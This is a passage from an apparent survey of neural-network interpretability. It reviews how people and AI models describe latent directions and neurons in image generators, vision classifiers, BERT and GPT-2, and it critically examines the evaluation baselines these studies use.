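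Accuracy varied widely between words. Among the 20 most frequent words in each scene type, workers were right 79 per cent of the time for attributes, 64 per cent for objects and 47 per cent for geometry. Every worker recognised "red" and "blue" in kitchens, but only 13 per cent of answers were right for "table" and "angle". All but one of the frequent attributes describe colour or light, so the 79 per cent is weak evidence about attributes such as "festive" or "welcoming".

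Schwettmann and colleagues also trained a simple classifier for each frequent word to tell pictures edited with that word's direction from pictures edited with other directions. The classifiers were right 73 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the scene type, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They learn from the edited pictures and never use the word's meaning, so their accuracy shows that a direction has a consistent effect but not that the word describes it. Accuracy for geometry was 72 per cent, so some geometry directions may have a consistent effect that words like "space" are too vague to identify.

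They report that workers recognised 94 per cent of the words more often than by chance. This is weak evidence for any single word, because someone guessing would get at least 4 of 15 answers right 54 per cent of the time.

The paper's text says that people in the cross-scene test recognised the right change "a majority of the time", but its table gives an average of 39 per cent, with no scene type above 43. That average is above chance. Under the same guessing model, it implies that people actually recognised the change in about 19 per cent of cases and guessed in the rest. They did best with words that described both scene types. Other words could require a picture unlike anything in the generator's training, such as a lake with appliances.

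The result for pairs is also hard to interpret, because two of the three wrong pictures were half right, showing one of the two correct words. For "tree" and "greener", the wrong pictures might show "tree" with "brown", "greener" with "larger", and "brown" with "larger". Someone who could see the trees but not the extra green would have to guess between two pictures, and would be right half the time. People could therefore score 44 per cent even if nobody ever recognised both words. Schwettmann and colleagues point out that people who chose wrongly tended to choose a half-right picture, but this would also happen if only one change were visible. Averaging may also hide a change, since each word contributes only half its usual step.

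### Why agreement is weak evidence

Schwettmann and colleagues also tested whether their directions were described more consistently than others. They collected ten descriptions for each of 600 layer-selective directions, 600 random directions, and 600 directions found with the method of *GANSpace* (2020), which uses the main axes along which a generator's activations vary. They compared different people's descriptions of the same direction using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning with a language model, and again used BLEU to measure shared wording.

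| Directions | Distinct words | Agreement in meaning (BERTScore) | Agreement in wording (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,316 | 0.375 | 8.86 |
| GANSpace | 2,975 | 0.343 | 8.24 |
| Layer-selective | 3,156 | 0.393 | 7.17 |

People used a richer vocabulary for the selected directions, but they agreed almost as well about the meaning of random ones, and their wording for the random ones was more similar. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a direction has any special structure. If a random step turns a green lake brown, ten people who see the change will probably all mention brown, but they may disagree about what the same step does to another picture. In Voynov and Babenko's stricter procedure, assessors saw each direction applied to ten latent vectors and judged whether it worked consistently and changed only one thing.

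A useful control would compare descriptions of different directions in the same scene type, because people who describe lakes will often mention water, trees and sky regardless of what has changed. The gap between 0.375 and 0.393 would be important if unrelated descriptions scored 0.36, but would hardly matter if they scored 0.10.

The editing test is better evidence. All four edited pictures use directions from the same vocabulary, so randomly assigning words to directions would give an average score of 25 per cent. The actual score of 66 per cent shows that many words correspond to their directions. However, Schwettmann and colleagues ran this test only on words from layer-selective directions. Since the regression is close to averaging, descriptions of random directions might have produced an equally good vocabulary.

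Random directions can also have describable effects in language models. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 72, 60 and 40 per cent passed its test for a visible effect on the model's text. None produced the assistant-like behaviour that the paper attributes to particular features, so in that case the kind of effect a direction had was much better evidence than whether it had one.

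In other spaces, random directions can change the picture much less than chosen ones. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) changed the vector that represents a word in the prompt of a newer image generator, and measured the visible change with DreamSim, a score for how different two pictures look. Random changes scored between 0.07 and 0.10, while changes of the same size along directions their method found scored between 0.22 and 0.29. A likely reason is that prompt vectors occupy only a small part of their space. A GAN's latent vectors spread equally in all directions, so the generator has learned to produce plausible pictures along random directions too.

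### One word for several changes

The regression treats "red" as the same change wherever it occurs. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because red hair and red brick are different colors. Suppose the direction $(1, 0)$ makes a cottage's roof red, $(0, 1)$ makes its door red, and people describe both changes as "red". The regression will then place "red" halfway between the two directions, and a step that way will redden both the roof and the door.

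"Brighter" has a similar problem across scenes. A kitchen may get brighter from extra lamps, and a cottage from stronger sunlight. This may explain some of the drop from 66 to 39 per cent, although changing the scene type also changes how the generator responds to $z$. Some words transfer well. On their project page, Schwettmann and colleagues show a direction for "spooky", learned from cottages, that produces a spooky reflection on a lake.

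They also show that subtracting "winter" produces spring and subtracting "blue" adds orange. Someone who asked for less blue might have expected grey, so subtracting a direction may do more than remove what its word names.

*PolyGandr* (2026), which describes a tool for editing generated pictures, treats steering directions in general as a vector field, so the direction for "red" can vary with the starting point $z$ and is written $d_{\text{red}}(z)$. Using one global direction amounts to assuming that this function is constant.

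### Newer image generators

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating pictures from text. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a prompt. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) argues that the shift to diffusion models calls into question the idea of a latent space in which one vector summarises a picture. Diffusion models also learn from captions, so a match with words is weaker evidence, as it is with CLIP.

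Recent methods often replace the human describers. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, finds the main ways their CLIP vectors vary, and trains a small add-on to the generator for each. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then names the changes from pairs of pictures. Because the directions are found using CLIP, they may reflect its categories as well as the generator's. Skierś and colleagues avoid this by calculating directions from the generator itself, but they note that some have no clear interpretation. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) defines directions with prompts such as "a female doctor", so no one has to name them afterwards. This works well for measuring known concepts, but the names come from the prompts rather than from anyone's description of the changes.

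Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe features in the image generator FLUX.1. When they edited pictures with these features, the effect depended on the prompt, the same kind of dependence on context that limited the 2021 vocabulary. For example, a feature for anime style changed the result for "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

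People still write free-form descriptions in some studies. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described 100 features from sets of generated pictures, without knowing which method had produced each set. The paper treats closer agreement between the descriptions as a sign of clearer pictures, so it too would need a baseline showing how closely descriptions of unrelated features agree.

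In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represent each feature by the average vector of 64 picture patches that activate it strongly, instead of a written description. The vectors come from SigLIP 2, which compares pictures with text as CLIP does, so a query such as "red dress" can select the feature with the closest vector. The query works better if they first subtract the vector for "dress", which leaves mainly the colour. Because the subtraction is specific to dresses, "red" for a dress and "red" for a brick can lead to different features.

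The researchers tested the selected features on 1,000 editing cases. The best single features achieved up to 86 per cent of the improvement produced by a direction calculated from the generator's activations for the desired picture. But the researchers used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the edits, and they chose the step size with the highest score in each case. An error in how SigLIP 2 relates words to pictures could therefore affect the selection and the score in the same way. Asking people to choose among four edited pictures, as in the 2021 study, would provide an independent check.

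## Vision neurons described in 60,000 human annotations

Schwettmann and colleagues had to search an image generator for directions worth describing. A neuron is also a direction, but the network's design fixes it in advance, so people can skip the search and name what the images that activate it most have in common. Because a large image network has tens of thousands of neurons, researchers have tried to automate the naming, first with a fixed list of labels and later with a program trained on sentences people wrote.

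### Matching neurons to a fixed list of labels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) took its labels from five image datasets in which people had marked what appears where. The combined dataset, Broden, covers scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

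The method treats each channel of an image network as a unit and looks for the label that best fits its activation map. It first sets a cut-off $T_k$ for unit $k$ that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed, counting every position in every picture:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.$$

It then enlarges the activation map to the size of the picture and takes the pixels above the cut-off as the unit's mask. The score for a label is the intersection over union (IoU) from the pets example, but computed by counting pixels across all the pictures instead of counting whole pictures. Bau and colleagues score each unit against 1,197 concepts and call it a detector for the highest-scoring concept if that IoU is above 0.04.

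That cut-off, an IoU of 0.04, is low. If a concept covers as many pixels as the unit's mask, only 7.7 per cent of the mask has to fall on the concept. Chance would give 0.5 per cent, so the match is real, but more than nine tenths of the pixels that activate the unit could show something else.

Bau and colleagues asked people to check the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 pictures with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison covers only units for which raters had already accepted a human description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, and a second group accepted 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The method can only use labels from Broden, which has few suitable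 words for the simple patterns that early layers detect. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

### Rotating a layer's axes

Finding neurons that detect concepts doesn't show that neurons are special, because if concepts lie along most directions in a layer, any set of axes will match many labels. Earlier research had reported no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of them.

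To test this, Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer as a vector $f(x)$ and multiplied it by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$. Such a matrix rotates the space without changing any lengths or angles. Each coordinate of $Qf(x)$ is a weighted sum of the original channels, and no information is lost, because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then

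$$g\big(Q^\top (Q f(x))\big) = g(f(x)),$$

so a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same outputs as before.

A rotation can create matches as well as destroy them. In the two-neuron layer from the introduction, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces the fur and indoor axes with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt 2$. The first dog's activation changes from $(0.9, 0.8)$ to about $(1.20, -0.07)$. "Fur" no longer has an axis, but "pet" now does, because the sum separates the pets from the other animals.

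Randomly rotating the axes of a layer in AlexNet cut the number of different concepts with a matching unit by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer contains the same information as the original, and Bau and colleagues tested it with the same pictures and labels, so none of these can explain the difference. About a fifth as many concepts still had a matching unit when the axes were arbitrary, so a matching label for one neuron is weaker evidence than it looks. The control used only random directions, so carefully chosen ones might still match concepts better than neurons do.

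The neuron labels also reflect how a network was trained. A network trained to colour in grey pictures developed almost no colour detectors, as we would expect if its inputs contained no colour. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

### Combining labels with "and", "or" and "not"

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the labels and the overlap score but allowed labels to be combined into logical formulas. Their program starts with the ten best single labels. It then repeatedly extends each candidate with "and", "or" or "and not" plus another label, keeping the ten best results each time. One unit in a scene classifier had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-label formula that covers "pitch", "volleyball court" and "tennis court", among others, but rules out "football field" raised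 this to 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports fields in general.

Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. Some rise was inevitable, because the search picks the formula that scores best, and allowing longer formulas adds candidates without removing any. Running the same search on rotated axes would show how much of the gain comes from the extra candidates alone.

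Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The formulas sometimes indirectly described a concept missing from the list, such as "cradle or autobus or fire escape" for vertical rails.

In this network, accuracy tended to be higher on inputs that activated the neurons with the best-fitting formulas ($r = 0.31$). In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy tended to be lower on such inputs ($r = -0.60$). Many of that network's easily described neurons respond to crude cues that happen to go with one answer in the training data, such as the word "sleeping", so a good description can reveal a network's reliance on such cues.

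An exhaustive search is hardly practical, because 1,105 labels and three connectives give about 12 billion formulas of up to three labels. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that keeping only the best few formulas at each step may miss the best one overall, and looks for ways to guarantee finding it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of people to mark the pixels, so users can add concepts that nobody has labelled by hand.

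### What people wrote about 20,000 neurons

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, by Hernandez and colleagues, describes neurons in natural language instead of choosing labels from a fixed list. Its method, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), represents each neuron by its exemplar set, here the 15 images that activate it most, each with a mask showing where the neuron responds.

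Mechanical Turk workers saw these sets and had to summarise in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions. They took about 30 seconds and earned 8 cents per description. Three workers described each neuron, which gave about 60,000 descriptions.

| Network | Trained to | Neurons, ImageNet version | Neurons, Places365 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | classify pictures | 1,152 | 1,376 |
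| ResNet-152, a much deeper classifier | classify pictures | 3,904 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | generate pictures | 3,744 | 4,992 |
| DINO | represent pictures, without labels | 1,200 | none |

For one neuron, the three answers were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three could well describe the same 15 pictures. The second gives a property that might predict the neuron's activation on a new picture, whereas the first mostly lists what the annotator saw.

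Hernandez and colleagues then trained a captioning program on these descriptions. It takes a neuron's 15 pictures and masks and produces a sentence. This training doesn't change the subject network. Because the program learns entirely from human descriptions, its sentences reflect what people tend to notice and how they phrase it. The pictures and masks are its only information about the neuron, so if two neurons in different networks had the same set, MILAN would describe them identically, however differently they behaved on other images.

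### Choosing a specific phrase over a common one

A captioning program tends to play safe. Hernandez and colleagues show a neuron that activates on grass near animals but not on grass alone. "Green areas" would be true of its exemplar set, but it would also be true of many other sets. To favour descriptions that fit this set in particular, they start from the pointwise mutual information between a description $d$ and an exemplar set $E$, which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

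$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log \frac{p(d, E)}{p(d)\,p(E)} = \log \frac{p(d \mid E)}{p(d)} = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d).$$

The captioning program estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe this set with $d$. A separate language model, trained only on the text of the annotations, estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron at all. Subtracting $\log p(d)$ rewards rare phrases. With full weight it rewards them too much, because it penalises ordinary words such as "the" and produces broken English. Hernandez and colleagues therefore give it a weight $\lambda$:

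$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

Here is how three phrases might fare for the grass neuron, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Phrase | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Score, $\lambda = 0$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green areas" | 0.02 | 0.01 | **−3.91** | −2.99 | 0.69 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.01 | 0.00001 | −4.61 | **−2.30** | 6.91 |
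| "grass animals hoof near" | 0.00001 | $10^{-9}$ | −11.51 | −7.37 | **9.21** |

With $\lambda = 0$, the vague phrase wins because people would use it slightly more often for this set. With $\lambda = 1$, the garbled phrase wins simply because hardly anyone would ever write it. The middle value picks the specific phrase. In general, a specific phrase $s$ beats a vague phrase $v$ if

$$\frac{p(s \mid E)}{p(v \mid E)} > \left(\frac{p(s)}{p(v)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

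In this example, "grass near animals" is a thousand times rarer than "green areas", and $0.001^{0.2} \approx 0.25$. It therefore scores higher if the captioning program assigns it at least about a quarter of the probability of "green areas" for this set. To further guard against nonsense, MILAN applies the formula only to candidates that already have a high $p(d \mid E)$, up to a maximum of 50.

The describer still produces blander descriptions than the human annotators, averaging 2.7 words rather than 4.5 and using about 1,000 different words rather than 4,600.

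### Agreement with the annotators

To test MILAN on an unfamiliar network, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on the annotations for six networks and compared its output for the seventh with what people had written. They scored the comparison with BERTScore, as Schwettmann and colleagues did. Its language model turns each word into a vector that also depends on the words around it, and the score pairs each word with the most similar word in the other description. If $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are the vectors for the human description and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ those for the automatic one,

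$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_j \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \max_i \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

"Crimson petals" can therefore score well against "red flowers" without sharing a word. Even unrelated sentences get a fairly high $F$, so researchers often rescale it to give such pairs a score near 0. Hernandez and colleagues appear to have done this, since their figures are low.

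| Held-out network | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioning program alone | MILAN | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN gets the highest BERTScore for every network, and the mutual information formula improves on the captioning program alone. But BERTScore measures how closely a description resembles what people wrote, not how well it predicts the neuron's activity. This favors MILAN, which learned to write like the annotators, over Network Dissection, which can only give a single label. Logical formulas score close to zero, although they fit the neurons' activation maps better than single labels do.

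MILAN agrees with the annotators better than they agree with each other, so the agreement between annotators, which the paper's appendix reports, isn't a ceiling. This doesn't make MILAN a better observer than a person, because a program trained on tens of thousands of descriptions can learn to give answers near the middle of the range. If three people's answers lie at 0, 3 and 6 on a line, they are 4 apart on average, but an answer at 3 is only 2 away from them on average.

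In a later experiment, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) compared descriptions from several methods with the human annotations for 103 ResNet-152 neurons, chosen because at least two of the three annotators roughly agreed. They also gave every neuron the same label, "depictions", which scored 0.854 on BERTScore (apparently without the rescaling), ahead of MILAN at 0.847 and their own method at 0.849. The gaps are small, but a label that is the same for every neuron contains no information about any of them. Bai and colleagues conclude that the annotations are too noisy to rank the methods. A constant label would have been a useful baseline in the original comparison.

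Hernandez and colleagues present the BERTScores as a sanity check. They argue that such a tool should be judged by what people can do with it, and they try three uses.

### Removing neurons by their descriptions

In the first, MILAN described the neurons of ResNet-18, a smaller classifier. Hernandez and colleagues ranked the neurons by a property of their descriptions, such as the number of adjectives, and removed them in that order, 2 per cent at a time. Accuracy fell faster than with random removal when they started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combined very dissimilar words, like "dog faces and cupcakes".

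So the descriptions carry some information about how much a neuron matters, but perhaps only because they reflect which layer the neuron is in. Neurons described with adjectives are most common in early layers, and neurons whose descriptions contain dissimilar words are most common in late ones. Damage to an early layer affects every later layer, which could produce the same pattern even if the descriptions told us nothing else about the neuron. Comparing each neuron with random neurons from the same layer would separate the two explanations.

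Hernandez and colleagues also examined a neuron that MILAN had described with both animals and vehicles. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, the network classified the result as "amphibian", an ImageNet category that contains amphibious vehicles. The classification was therefore reasonable, although they interpret it as a confusion between vehicles and animals.

The second use was to audit networks trained on a version of ImageNet in which faces are blurred to protect people's privacy. Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether these networks still develop neurons for faces. They ran MILAN on 12 such networks and on the same 12 designs trained on ordinary ImageNet, with unblurred pictures in the exemplar sets. They then searched the descriptions for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes" and inspected the matching neurons. They found 213 neurons selective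 for human faces in the ordinary networks and 142 in those trained on blurred faces. Several of those 142 seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces.

Blurring therefore removed only about a third of the face neurons that MILAN could find, possibly because ImageNet is full of dogs, whose faces remain visible, and a neuron that detects dogs' faces may respond to people's too. The search reduced a huge number of neurons to a list short enough for people to check, but it missed any face neurons that MILAN described in other words, and we don't know how many there were.

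The third use is the strongest test. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise ten kinds of object, with the correct name written in the corner of half the training pictures. In the test pictures the written name was random and usually wrong, and accuracy was 58.8 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent on pictures without misleading text. MILAN used the words "text", "word" or "letter" to describe 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. They measured how much removing each of these 300 units reduced accuracy on ordinary validation pictures, then removed the units in order, starting with those that had reduced it least.

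Removing 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, which closes a little under half of the gap. Using the same ranking to choose from all the neurons, whatever their descriptions, gained less than 1 point, so the descriptions helped in a way that the ranking alone did not. However, the number 13 was chosen using the misleading test pictures. Using only the validation pictures to decide when to stop would have removed 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points. This is the fairer figure, since someone repairing a real network wouldn't have the test pictures. The experiment also involves just one network, and a useful comparison would be to apply the same ranking to 300 randomly chosen neurons.

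### Noodle dishes, athletes and other mistakes

Hernandez and colleagues show several kinds of failure in MILAN's descriptions. MILAN labeled one neuron "noodle dishes", though the neuron's images include brass instruments and the annotator had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". It labeled another neuron "similar color patterns" where a person had written "sea life". It can also describe the surroundings instead of the highlighted region, as when it generated "athletes" for a neuron that responds to the crowd.

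The researchers call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy. Annotators make mistakes, and the captioning program may behave unpredictably on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Fifteen pictures may also give a misleading impression of a neuron, a problem researchers have documented in text models too.

### Newer describers

Most later methods replace the 60,000 annotations with large models already trained on captions. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use CLIP to rate how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each picture, then find the word whose ratings best match the neuron's activations. Their preferred measure softens MILAN's formula by letting a picture belong partly to the exemplar set. The method labels five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

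Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, uses one model to caption the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron and a language model to summarise the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the method chooses a description based partly on how strongly these pictures activate the neuron. This step tests the description because the generated pictures may lack features that the original ones shared by accident.

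In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) use generated images to score other researchers' methods for describing neurons. Their main score, the AUC, is the probability that an image generated from the description activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. They first checked this score on output neurons, whose meaning is known. The correct category names scored 0.98 to 0.99, and random names 0.44 to 0.49. For hidden neurons in six networks, CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and MILAN only between 0.44 and 0.65. MILAN scored low partly because it produces phrases like "white areas" and even "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. It is fair to penalize "nothing" for this, but not "white areas", which may be a good description of a neuron in an early layer.

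*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to improve its descriptions over several rounds. Its examples include "killer whale", with an AUC of 0.95, and "carousel", with 0.99.

Crowd comparisons rank description methods quite differently depending on which pictures people see. Bai and colleagues showed raters a neuron's ten top pictures and asked how well each description fitted them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked people which pictures a description applies to, including pictures that hardly activate the neuron. They used the answers to estimate how well the description correlates with the neuron's activation over the whole dataset. They could afford human raters for only five methods, so they first screened a larger number with SigLIP in place of the raters.

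| Describer | Rating of top pictures (1 to 5), ResNet-50 | Correlation with SigLIP as rater, ResNet-50 | Correlation with human raters, average for two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 0.12 | not tested |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 0.09 | not tested |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT (chooses among category names) | not tested | 0.19 | 0.12 |
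| MAIA (a language model that runs its own experiments) | not tested | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | not tested | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Describe-and-Dissect easily won the first comparison but had no advantage in the second. Much of its poor average there comes from the second network, a vision transformer. On ResNet-50 it was about level with CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and colleagues think that methods that use only the pictures that activate a neuron most give descriptions that are too specific, and so miss what activates the neuron more weakly.

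Linear Explanations ranks first, probably because it is the only one of the five methods that fits its label to the whole range of activations. The comparison may favour it slightly, because the method uses SigLIP to find its labels and Oikarinen and colleagues use SigLIP to choose the pictures that raters see. It still ranked first when they left SigLIP's estimates out of the final scores.

Even the best method's correlation is only 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation, though careless answers from raters probably lower it. Some of the shortfall comes from limiting each description to a single concept. When Linear Explanations can use a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts "dog" and two parts "cat", its automatic score for the vision transformer rises from 0.30 to 0.35, with about two concepts per neuron.

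## Language-model neurons explained by people and by GPT-4

People can interpret a neuron in a language model much as they interpret a vision neuron, by reading the sentences that activate it most and looking for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this with four collections of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning within one collection, but that meaning changed from one collection to the next.

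### One neuron with three meanings

BERT is a language model that converts text into vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 768-number vector that its last layer produces for a marker added to the start of each sentence, and treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences are questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences begin with a date and report an event. In the top sentences from the novels, a character takes out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had read only the Quora sentences would probably have labelled the neuron "song titles" with some confidence.

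To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in each of many sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not which kind of set they were reading.

| Sentences shown | Number annotated | Both people found a pattern | One person did | Sentences fitting the pattern, out of 10 |
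|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The 14 per cent for random sentences shows that people do not find patterns everywhere, so the top sentences do have something in common. But people found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons. In AlexNet, by contrast, randomly rotating a layer's axes left most of the concepts that had a matching unit without one. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

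### Why the top sentences look alike

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the way sentences are spread through BERT's activation space.

BERT gives similar vectors to similar sentences, so the vectors form clusters. The sentences furthest along a direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, to the point where a simple linear classifier can usually tell which collection a sentence came from. Here is a made-up example in two dimensions:

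| Cluster | Collection | Position | Reading along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions about songs | Quora | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.9 |
| questions about jobs | Quora | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.2 |
| dated events | Wikipedia | (0.9, −0.6) | 0.9 |
| animals | Wikipedia | (0.1, −0.8) | 0.1 |

The direction $(1, 0)$ seems to mean "songs" to someone who reads Quora and "dated events" to someone who reads Wikipedia. Neither label is right, because both clusters have the same value along this direction.

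If this explanation is correct, the top sentences for a direction with a clear pattern should be about as close to each other as a sentence is to its nearest neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how much these two sets of similarities overlapped. The overlap was 0.026 for sets of top sentences with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one ($p = 0.0004$). This difference supports the explanation, but both values are low, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect the explanation accounts for. Differences between annotators also contributed, since some found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

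Some directions do have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word steadily rose or fell in frequency from group to group. This happened in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of neuron–word pairs. If the groups were in random order, it would happen in one collection $2/5! \approx 1.7$ per cent of the time, and in all four less than once in ten million. The words were mostly common, such as "can" and "is", and a reader looking for a shared topic in ten sentences would hardly notice them.

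The study may be a hard case because its vectors summarise whole sentences, while later work mostly examines activations on single tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### Explain, simulate, score

Two years later, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) replaced the human reader with GPT-4. They studied GPT-2 XL, a smaller and older language model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in total. Their method has three steps.

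The first step is to explain the neuron. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the researchers ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and selected the five with the neuron's highest activation on any token. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and wrote a short explanation.

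GPT-4 then simulates the neuron. It receives the explanation and some new excerpts, but not the real activations, and predicts each token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10 (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026).

The score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real activations, calculated over all tokens together. This is the same formula as for the pets unit in the introduction, with tokens in place of pictures.

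Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, list some of the neurons that Bills and colleagues found. One activates on "had", but only where things could have been different. Suppose that two excerpts are "If she had left" and "She had a dog", and that GPT-4 has proposed two explanations. The activations are invented:

| | If | she | had | left | She | had | a | dog | Score |
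|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "the word 'had'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Simulated from "'had' in hypothetical statements" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

For the first explanation, the real activations have a mean of 1.25 and the simulated ones a mean of 2.5. The numerator of the correlation is $80 - 8 \times 1.25 \times 2.5 = 55$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{55.5 \times 150} \approx 91.2$, so the score is 0.60. If the simulator had predicted 5 instead of 10 each time, the score would be the same, because correlation does not depend on scale.

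If the second excerpt had been "She owns a dog", both explanations would have led to the same predictions and scored 0.97.

### How GPT-4's explanations scored

OpenAI, which published the study, reports that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. It also says that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a mean score of 0.160 in a sample of 400 of the neurons. Scores were lower for larger subject networks.

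Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write explanations. The contractors' explanations scored better than GPT-4's, but both scored poorly in absolute terms. The contractors' low scores suggest that GPT-4's writing was only part of the problem. Many neurons may respond to several unrelated things, or to something with no short description.

A real neuron's score can't settle this, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Bills and colleagues therefore made "neuron puzzles", artificial patterns of activation designed to fit a known explanation. Lee and colleagues later used all 19 puzzles to compare ways of presenting the excerpts. They measured how similar each of GPT-4's explanations was to the correct one, using the cosine between vectors that represent the two texts. The original format scored 0.856, and a simpler one, the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens,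 scored 0.866. These scores can be used to rank the formats, but they don't show how many puzzles GPT-4 solved. On real neurons, the simpler format clearly helped the weaker GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to GPT-4.

The score also depends on which excerpts are used. Most neurons activate rarely, so random excerpts may contain very few activations to predict (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of top and random excerpts. This makes the score less noisy but favours explanations that fit a neuron's strongest activations and miss its weaker ones.

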